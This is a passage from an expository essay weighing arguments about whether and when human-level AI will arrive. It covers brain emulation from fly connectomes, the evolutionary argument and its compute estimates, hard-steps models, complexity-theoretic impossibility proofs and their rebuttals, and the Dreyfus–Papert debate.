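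In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map yet, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The builder of the Beat Saber fly had trained it heavily on one song, and it could not play others. In some other projects, a flexible trained program produced most of the behavior and the wiring map was irrelevant.

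Mineault explains that such a map gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not the strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells. Even without these details, a model based on the wiring can predict some brain functions. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a model fly brain the same properties and set the strength of all the connections with one adjustable constant. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that drive feeding. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, most published models have predicted simple functions like this one, which researchers already understood from recordings.

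Lifelike movement alone does not show that a model has captured an animal's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, with a video of the model brain controlling a virtual body. The company's more technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the work as a first step that was "still very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also make a virtual fly walk after enough training.

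The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now regard human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", though likely a few decades away. The evidence supports the claim that emulation will happen better than it supports the timeline. Nobody has found an obstacle that looks permanent, and brain mapping has improved enormously. But researchers have yet to produce a validated emulation of any animal, so they have no record of progress from one species to the next from which to estimate how long a human brain might take.

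### Two versions of the evolutionary argument

The evolutionary argument does not depend on knowing how the brain works. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and animals with brains likewise show that intelligence is possible. Chalmers adds that engineers should in principle be able to work much faster than evolution because they have foresight, which evolution lacked.

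Shulman and Bostrom found two arguments here. One is about how hard the problem is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution managed this, the task was "non-hard" for it.
3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find human-level AI extremely difficult to build.
4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.

The other argument has the same first two premises but relies on a particular method. On this argument, engineers will before long have computers fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution on a human timescale. They will use genetic algorithms, which make many varied copies of a program, keep the ones that do best and vary those again. Some of the resulting programs will have human-level intelligence.

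Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't infer how hard human-level AI is for engineers just from how hard intelligence was for evolution. The inference also assumes that AI researchers are good at finding clever solutions, and the history of life provides no evidence about that. Too much confidence in researchers would make the argument pointless, since brilliant engineers could solve the problem even if evolution had found it extremely hard. The argument is therefore most useful to people who think engineers are about as good as evolution at this kind of search, or somewhat better.

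Training a neural network differs from evolution, but both search by small improvements. The successes of neural networks since 2012 are some evidence that such a search can find complicated mental abilities at a price people can pay.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

For the argument from genetic algorithms, Shulman and Bostrom estimate how many neurons a computer would have to simulate to test as many brains as evolution did. They assume that only evolution's work on nervous systems is relevant, because computers run on electricity and engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

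Insects dominate the neuron count. There are about 10^19 of them, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is deliberately generous, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply it by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Before agriculture, humans accounted for fewer than 10^18 of these.

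Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so 10^9 years is a safe upper figure. To fit that into one year, the computer must run 10^9 times faster than life:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 = 10^34 neuron-seconds of simulation per second

This requires 10^37 operations per second if each neuron-second takes 1,000 operations, and about 10^44 with the most detailed neuron models. Treating groups of neurons as units could reduce the simple model's requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to as little as 10^34. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44, so their lower end is a thousand times smaller than their components imply. If this is an error, it makes the task look easier but changes little.

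The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second and fell short by a factor of 10^15 to 10^28. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, closing the smallest gap would take about 100 years and the largest about 188. Supercomputers have since passed 10^18 operations per second, roughly as that rate predicts, but nearly all of the gap remains.

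But nobody would rerun evolution as it happened. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, set a graded series of tests and skip mutations that had always failed. In nature, intelligence was only one of many things that helped animals to reproduce, and often it didn't help. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes time to mature, so it isn't worth having for an animal that will probably die young. Much selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and lineages got stuck with designs that were better than any small variation on them but far from the best available.

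Engineers might also test a program with far fewer operations than it takes to simulate an animal's whole life. But the calculation leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Simulating a world accurately down to its microphysics would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence needs such a world, and think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

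Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much all this would save. For all anyone knows, they wrote, it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", where each order is a factor of ten. The smallest requirement with the largest saving gives 10^31 ÷ 10^25, or a million operations per second, which a home computer could reach decades ago. The largest requirement with the smallest saving gives 10^39 operations per second, far beyond any machine in prospect. Because the range is so wide, the calculation can't establish that engineers will soon be able to rerun evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it could be made to do so.

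### What our own existence shows

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. The fact that it evolved on Earth may be no evidence of how often it evolves elsewhere, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

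Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever develops it. The inhabitants of such a lucky planet would look back on a history that ended in intelligence, just as everyone does in the first case, and might well wrongly conclude that engineers could produce intelligence too.

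Whether our existence is evidence for one possibility over another depends on how to reason about being one observer among many, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers.

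Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, the probability of that discovery is 1 on heads and 10/1,000 on tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101. If you add self-indication, you considered tails 100 times as likely as heads before that discovery, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel, and your credence in heads is 1/2.

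Under self-sampling, every intelligent being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that evolution is easy or hard. The evidence has probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. This assumes a universe large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere even if it is extremely rare. The observable universe has far fewer than 10^1000 planets. If nothing existed beyond it, the hard case would almost certainly produce no observers, and our existence would be strong evidence against that case. But many cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the universe is vastly larger or infinite.

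The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution by a likelihood ratio of 10^1000, because easy evolution leads to that many times more planets with observers like us. Almost no other evidence could outweigh this. If the odds started even and biologists then found evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to 1 in favour of easy evolution.

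Many people are suspicious of the self-indication assumption because it yields such a strong result without any fossil evidence. Another startling consequence is that anyone who gives any positive credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to self-indication, and some philosophers accept all these consequences. A forecaster who is unsure about the assumption would do better to look for evidence that counts whether or not it holds.

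### Crows, octopuses and the timing of evolution

Such evidence can come from abilities that human ancestors never needed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers or on only 1% of them. People could exist without bats, so finding bats on Earth favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1. Similarly, if complex learning or tool use evolved several times in separate lineages, at most one of those occasions was necessary for us to exist.

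The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, crows and parrots match great apes on cognitive tests, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Bird and mammal forebrains have quite different structures, so evidently more than one kind of brain can produce these abilities.

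This makes it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to something like a crow took extraordinary luck, but it does not rule it out. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons themselves may have been extremely unlikely to evolve. The animals also share a planet, so their intelligence may depend on the same lucky events. For example, the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs may have allowed intelligence to evolve in crows and elephants as well as in people.

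The similarity between species may also be superficial. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, a 2025 paper, challenges the popular idea that separate lineages evolved the same general-purpose intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people by methods that are hard to extend to anything else. An octopus's brain could likewise work by methods that don't lead to general intelligence.

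No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the last stage of its evolution was hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a separate argument from the timing of evolution. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has somewhat more than a billion habitable years left, so intelligence took a large part of the time available to it. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should probably have appeared earlier. If it typically takes far longer than planets last, then the few civilisations that exist evolved by luck before their planets became uninhabitable, and a late arrival like ours is unsurprising. Carter saw no reason why the typical time should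 match the lifetime of a planet, so he concluded that intelligence is probably very rare.

The same reasoning limits how many lucky breaks evolution can have had. An evolutionary step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within one hour. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours takes about as long as one that normally takes ten, and the time left after the last lock is similar too.

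For Earth, with 4.5 billion years gone and about 1.1 billion left, the remaining time is about a fifth of the total. That is what one would expect from four hard steps, which divide the period into five roughly equal gaps. If there were n hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes as early as Earth did is about:

(4.5 ÷ 5.6)^n

For seven steps this is about 22%, close to the 21% that Hanson calculated. For a hundred steps it is about 3 in 10 billion. So if the model is right, evolution on Earth can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future for life would imply even fewer. But the model doesn't limit how hard each step is, and the same paper points out that a single hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

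Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They suggest that early Earth was unsuitable for complex cells and animals, and that each stage followed fairly quickly once the environment allowed it. On this view humans evolved "on time", and Carter's coincidence can be explained without hard steps. If they are right, the evolutionary argument becomes considerably stronger, because the delays came from environmental conditions, such as the state of the atmosphere, that engineers don't have to wait for.

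For AI, the location of the hard steps in evolution matters most. If they were in the origin of life or of complex cells, they are no obstacle to people who already have computers. Under Hanson's model, there was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. Together with the evidence from crows and octopuses, this moderately supports the idea that building a mind is not extremely hard once nervous systems exist. There could still have been one very hard step, perhaps in the evolution of the neuron itself or between apes and humans.

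### From possible to practical

A sceptic can accept much of this and still argue, as Greenfield does, that what is possible in principle may never be practical. This is a good objection to the most extreme versions of both arguments, because nobody will simulate a brain atom by atom or rerun a billion years of insect evolution.

The human brain is evidence that human-level cognition could run on affordable equipment. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses around 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. But finding a design that works, or measuring an existing brain well enough to copy it, might prove impractical. The search for a design can take a long time even when there are working examples to study. Leonardo da Vinci had plenty of birds to study when he was sketching flying machines in the 1480s, and the Wright brothers flew more than four centuries later.

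Chalmers also notes that every approach to AI has proved surprisingly difficult and that pioneers have repeatedly made optimistic predictions that failed. Many of these predictions were reasonable at the time, so he thinks their failure should change our beliefs significantly. Suppose that in 1960 someone thought it equally likely that AI was easy, with a 0.9 chance of arriving within fifty years, or hard, with a 0.1 chance. By 2010 it had not arrived, an outcome with a probability of 0.1 if AI was easy and 0.9 if it was hard, so the odds that it was easy should have fallen to 1 to 9. Confidence that AI would arrive eventually need not have fallen nearly as much. Chalmers concluded that the balance of considerations still distinctly favoured AI being possible eventually. He doubted that direct programming would produce it but did not rule out machine learning, which has since produced most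 of the progress.

After reading Shulman and Bostrom, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested his case mainly on emulation. This ordering seems right. The existence of brains is very strong evidence that human-level AI is possible, and only someone who denies that the brain is a machine has much reason to disagree. The emulation argument also gives decent support to the forecast that such AI will arrive, provided that research continues for a long time and someone funds it. The evolutionary argument adds some reason to think that a search can succeed without a theory. The two arguments are not fully independent, because a strong dualist would reject both.

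Neither argument supplies a date. "Before long" is a premise of the emulation argument, and Chalmers could defend it only with rough guesses about what each century might bring. In the evolutionary argument, the difference between saving 5 orders of magnitude and saving 25 amounts to 134 years of hardware progress at the rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

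## Arguments that human cognition cannot be modelled or learned

Trained systems and living brains both give forecasters some reason to expect human-level AI. A few sceptics dismiss these reasons because they believe they can show that nobody will build it, or at least not for a very long time, whatever the trend in AI. If they are right, training has almost no chance of producing human-level AI. The two best-developed arguments of this kind come from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, and from the mathematics of complex systems.

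### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. They set out to prove that learning from human data cannot produce such a machine in practice.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real developer. Ingenia can draw error-free, unbiased examples of what people do in different situations, and may use any existing or future learning method. Ingenia also knows that some program capable of the behaviour exists. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use the examples to find a program that behaves in a roughly human way.

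In symbols, a situation s is a string of n binary digits, and D is the distribution that produces pairs of situations and behaviours. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. K is the length of the longest program that Ingenia has room to store. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K, and must succeed with probability at least δ(n) in making the following true:

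Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large.

This requirement is extremely weak. Suppose n = 100, ε = 1/n², and each situation has four possible behaviours, one of them human-like. Blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. If δ = 1/n, only one attempt in a hundred has to produce such a program.

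Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000, but 2^n is about 10^30, and a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 40,000 years to complete that many.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

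The proof works by showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists have good reason to think has no fast method. In this problem, someone supplies a way of drawing strings of n binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, together with a size limit k. They also promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program no longer than k always gives the right label.
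- **Chance:** no program of that length, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

The task is to say which. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that a problem of this kind is NP-hard. NP is a large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a set of exams into a timetable without clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

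Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times, on new samples each time.
3. Test every program it produces on further samples, and keep the best one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

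If the answer is "chance", no program of the permitted length can beat a coin toss, so Ingenia's method can't find one. If the answer is "perfect", a good program exists, and each run finds one that beats a coin toss with probability at least δ. If δ is 1 in 100, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is only about 1 in 23,000. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, Ingenia can't have one either.

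Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. Whether it is true is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. The theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption, that even methods using random choices can't solve every NP problem quickly, because Hirahara's proof and the procedure above both use random choices.

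Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that anything developers make in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language or perception. They argue that building the parts separately would not help, because developers who could build and join the parts quickly could also build the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out.

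### Where the proof goes wrong

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) points out that D changes meaning partway through the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Ingenia, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, provided a computer can sample from it efficiently. A method could be very good at learning human behaviour and useless on most of those other distributions. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every efficiently sampled distribution, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

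Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules, and people rarely utter random strings of words. The scenes people respond to are also structured, with some images much more likely than others. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that data with this kind of structure is hard to learn from.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out image recognition, which already works. Every step of the mathematics stays the same if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "the right label for a photograph from ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Yet in 2012 a neural network choosing from 1,000 labels put the right one among its first five guesses about 85% of the time. Five random guesses would include the right label 0.5% of the time.

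Guerzhoy gives another example of a learnable task that the proof would rule out. A program can easily learn to sort pictures of any size by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This example also answers a defender of the theorem who might object that ImageNet is one collection of a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns how the work grows as problems get bigger.

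The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst cases are. For example, SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can always solve it quickly if no condition involves more than two variables. Before calling a particular SAT problem intractable, one must therefore check that it isn't an easy case. Van Rooij and colleagues did not make the equivalent check for human behaviour. They made Ingenia's task easier by assuming perfect data and a low standard for success, but they also made it much harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. Their result therefore doesn't set a lower limit on how hard the real task is.

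The reduction has another weakness, which follows from a remark in Hirahara's paper. In the hard cases that the proof relies on, the correct rule is simply to add up the digits in certain positions and report whether the total is odd or even. Standard algebra finds such a rule easily, but it is hard to decide whether the rule fits in a program below the size limit. Writing the rule out in full takes about one binary digit for each digit of the input, so these cases are hard only when the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. AI developers don't have to keep their programs that short. A model with ten billion weights of 16 binary digits each takes up 160 billion binary digits, compared with about 8 million for an input document of a million characters. Other theorems, based on assumptions from cryptography, show that learning can be hard without a tight size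 limit, but they don't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is too weak to help, because it still allows data in which people talk nonsense. The journal that published the theorem has since published his rebuttal. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) continue to rely on the theorem, and emphasise that human abilities such as reasoning and communication can handle an unlimited range of situations. That is true, but it doesn't show that these abilities are hard to learn, since addition also covers an unlimited range of cases and its rule is simple enough for children to learn.

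Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved the opposite, so human behaviour might still be intractable to learn. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, and the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had one that suits photographs. Nobody knows whether developers will find biases that suit the whole of human thinking. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. This is a fair objection to anyone certain that it will arrive, but a forecaster who gives it a probability of 0.5 doesn't need a method that is guaranteed to work.

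Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either P equals NP or people exist through an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the standard assumption that P does not equal NP than to believe in the accident. This argument is weaker than his earlier rebuttal, because evolution had no human behaviour to imitate and so solved a different problem from Ingenia's. There is also an observation selection effect, since people could only ever observe a world in which the accident had happened, however unlikely it was.

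### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central belief about hard problems. This matters here if the 2024 theorem depended on it. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it with a faster method, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

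The theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis, only on the assumption that NP problems have no fast methods. The new algorithms are faster than anyone expected, but still not fast in that sense, and P versus NP remains open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow adds, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the new method applies to SAT problems with a fixed number of variables in each condition, not to NP problems in general. For example, it gives no improvement on the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

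The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens one claim by van Rooij and colleagues, that scaling up would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. Researchers used to cite the hypothesis to argue from NP-hardness to truly exponential growth, and they can no longer do so. Intractability means only that the work outgrows every fixed power of the input size n. The quantity n^(log₂ n) does that too, but at n = 100 it is about 2 × 10^13. A computer that needs 40,000 years for 2^100 steps would finish that many in a fraction of a millisecond.

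### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Mathematics rules out human-level AI altogether, according to Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book first came out in 2022, and the second edition keeps the same core argument. In outline, it runs:

1. Human-level AI needs a mathematical model of the human mind that is good enough to predict its behaviour and can run on a computer.
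2. The mind is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are hard to model for two reasons. Averaging over time and space loses essential information about them, and what they do next depends on much more than the last step or two. In a conversation between old friends, for example, a remark may make sense only because of a joke from an hour earlier, and facts about how people talk on average won't explain it.

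Trained systems are evidence against the first premise if "model" means a theory that predicts what people will do, because developers built systems that translate without writing down equations that predict what a human translator will write. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, since it is a function with billions of adjustable numbers. But that reply weakens the third premise, because developers can build models of this sort, and these models now handle a great deal of human language. Nobody has shown that they must stop short of human level.

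Conversation is a particularly difficult case for the argument. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying of language that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Developers have since trained models on samples of text, and although these models make mistakes, as people do, they hold long conversations in which an answer can depend on something thousands of words earlier.

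Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Smith's university, objects mainly to the demand for a perfect model. He argues that human-level AI needs at most to simulate a person's outputs, not to emulate the brain that produces them. The simulation need not be exact either, because people differ and a machine only has to fall within their range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

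A good simulation of the atmosphere can produce realistic spring weather, even though nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next spring. Similarly, a human-level machine has to behave competently, but it does not have to predict what any particular person would have done.

Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as ones that resist reliable prediction. That would make their third premise true by definition, and they would still have to show that thinking is complex in this sense. They also argue that complex systems don't fit any "known type" of mathematical model, but someone could still find a new type. Smith seems to accept this. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics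 greater than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe were "not holding our breath". This is a forecast that mathematicians won't make such a discovery, and it needs evidence like any other forecast.

The argument has more force against brain emulation, which does need a model of the brain. Even so, the model need not be as exact as the argument implies. Tiny differences grow, so an emulated brain might diverge from the original within seconds and still think just as well. A rough model can also make correct predictions, as Shiu's model of the fly brain did.

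Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the weaker claim that systems trained on past examples will perform badly when the world changes. This worry is reasonable and may turn out to be right, but mathematics alone won't settle it. Researchers can investigate it by giving the systems unfamiliar problems.

### What an impossibility proof would need

Carnot's limit on heat engines is a successful impossibility result. An engine that takes in heat at one temperature and releases it at a lower one can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of that heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the maximum is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. The limit is a specific number that applies to every possible design, and no existing engine exceeds it.

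A proof against human-level AI would similarly need an exact definition of human-level performance, and it would have to show that this performance itself is hard to achieve, not just that a much larger class of tasks containing it is hard. It would also have to cover every route to human-level AI. The AI-by-Learning theorem assumes that Ingenia learns only from samples of behaviour, so it doesn't apply to someone who also has a detailed scan of a brain. Because a human life contains a limited number of situations of limited size, the proof would have to show that the work is too great at that size, not just that it grows quickly as n increases without limit.

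Defining human-level performance may be the hardest part of proving that human-level AI is impossible. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can prove a theorem about human behaviour without a mathematical description of it. A full description would be a large part of a complete theory of cognition at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes. A sceptic who wants to prove impossibility may therefore need much of the theory that forecasters are criticised for lacking.

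A sceptic could show that computers can't match human cognition by finding one task that people can do and computers can't. For example, if people could quickly solve every case of some NP-hard problem, no fast program could match them, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. But people show no sign of such an ability. Tasks that people can't do either don't help the sceptic. Without the key, neither a program nor a person can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random, single-use key, so failing at this task doesn't put a program below human level.

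The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematical insight is an ability no computation can reproduce. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and they held that human mathematicians can see such truths. David Chalmers replied that Penrose's version assumes we can know our own reasoning to be sound, and that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines.

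## What a list of AI accomplishments is worth as evidence

Nobody has proved that human-level AI is impossible, and people who expect it often support their forecast with a list of what machines have done so far. They argue that since computers have beaten the world chess champion, learned to translate and write programs, and proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, computers will presumably in time do everything else that people can do. Both this argument and the standard objection to it are almost as old as AI research.

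### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was teaching at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that computers had made his subject obsolete. Brey (2001) writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that the RAND Corporation then hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research. RAND released his report over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led that research.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern of quick success with the easy parts, confident predictions, and then trouble in game playing, problem solving and translation. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years, no program could reliably use context to choose the right meaning of a word. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, said that the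 problems solved early on were "indeed many but just the simplest ones". Similarly, Herbert Gelernter wrote a program that proved school geometry theorems, and in 1960 he wrongly predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. It means treating early success at a task as proof that continuing the same way will reach the final goal.

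The story is convincing because we already know that trees have tops and that climbing skills don't help anyone build a rocket. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the route to human-level AI. The objection therefore shows only that early success isn't proof. To show that early success isn't even evidence, Dreyfus needed a further premise, that the remaining abilities differ in kind from those machines already have.

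He thought computers could handle rote association, and logic or games simple enough to calculate. He expected them to struggle with chess, which has too many possibilities to work through, and above all with everyday activities that follow no exact rules, such as using language. He argued that people manage these because they can sense what matters on a whole chessboard before examining any piece, separate the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He believed digital computers could do none of this and concluded that "the boundary is near".

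Dreyfus allowed that machine intelligence might be possible, but thought it would need a very different kind of machine, perhaps one more like a brain. His title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver from what looked like dirt and took this as encouragement to make gold. The alchemists' goal was possible, but their methods could not achieve it. As he points out, people did eventually make gold from lead, but they needed nuclear physics to do it.

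### Papert's answer

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus's evidence of stagnation came almost entirely from an anthology of the field's earliest papers. Dreyfus had emphasized a chess program's loss to a ten-year-old in 1960. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a newer program by Richard Greenblatt, which beat him easily.

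Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus had put the boundary for chess in the wrong place, and his method of locating boundaries was unreliable. If the program wasn't significant because it couldn't beat the world champion, Papert argued, then the "near" boundary might lie beyond the ability of most people.

Dreyfus had also argued that computers did better at checkers than at chess because a checkers program could explore all possibilities as far as twenty moves ahead. Papert took seven as a plausible number of legal moves in a typical checkers position, which gives 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16, sequences. A computer examining a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years to get through them. Checkers programs, like chess programs, therefore had to play without examining every possibility, so the games differed only in degree.

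Papert argued more generally that slow progress can have ordinary causes. Early programs were full of bugs. Machines that read print were slow to arrive because they had to be cheaper than typists. Dreyfus had contrasted them with the moon programme, which had about 10,000 times the research budget. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. A field can also look stagnant to outsiders because it is maturing. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas later specialists worked on metals or airflow and couldn't have built one.

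These are good replies to the claim that AI had stalled, but they don't show that progress will continue to human level. Papert's expectations were not especially accurate either. He thought intelligence would come from large amounts of knowledge and programming, and he called people romantics for hoping it would emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. But today's neural networks start with random weights and organise themselves in training.

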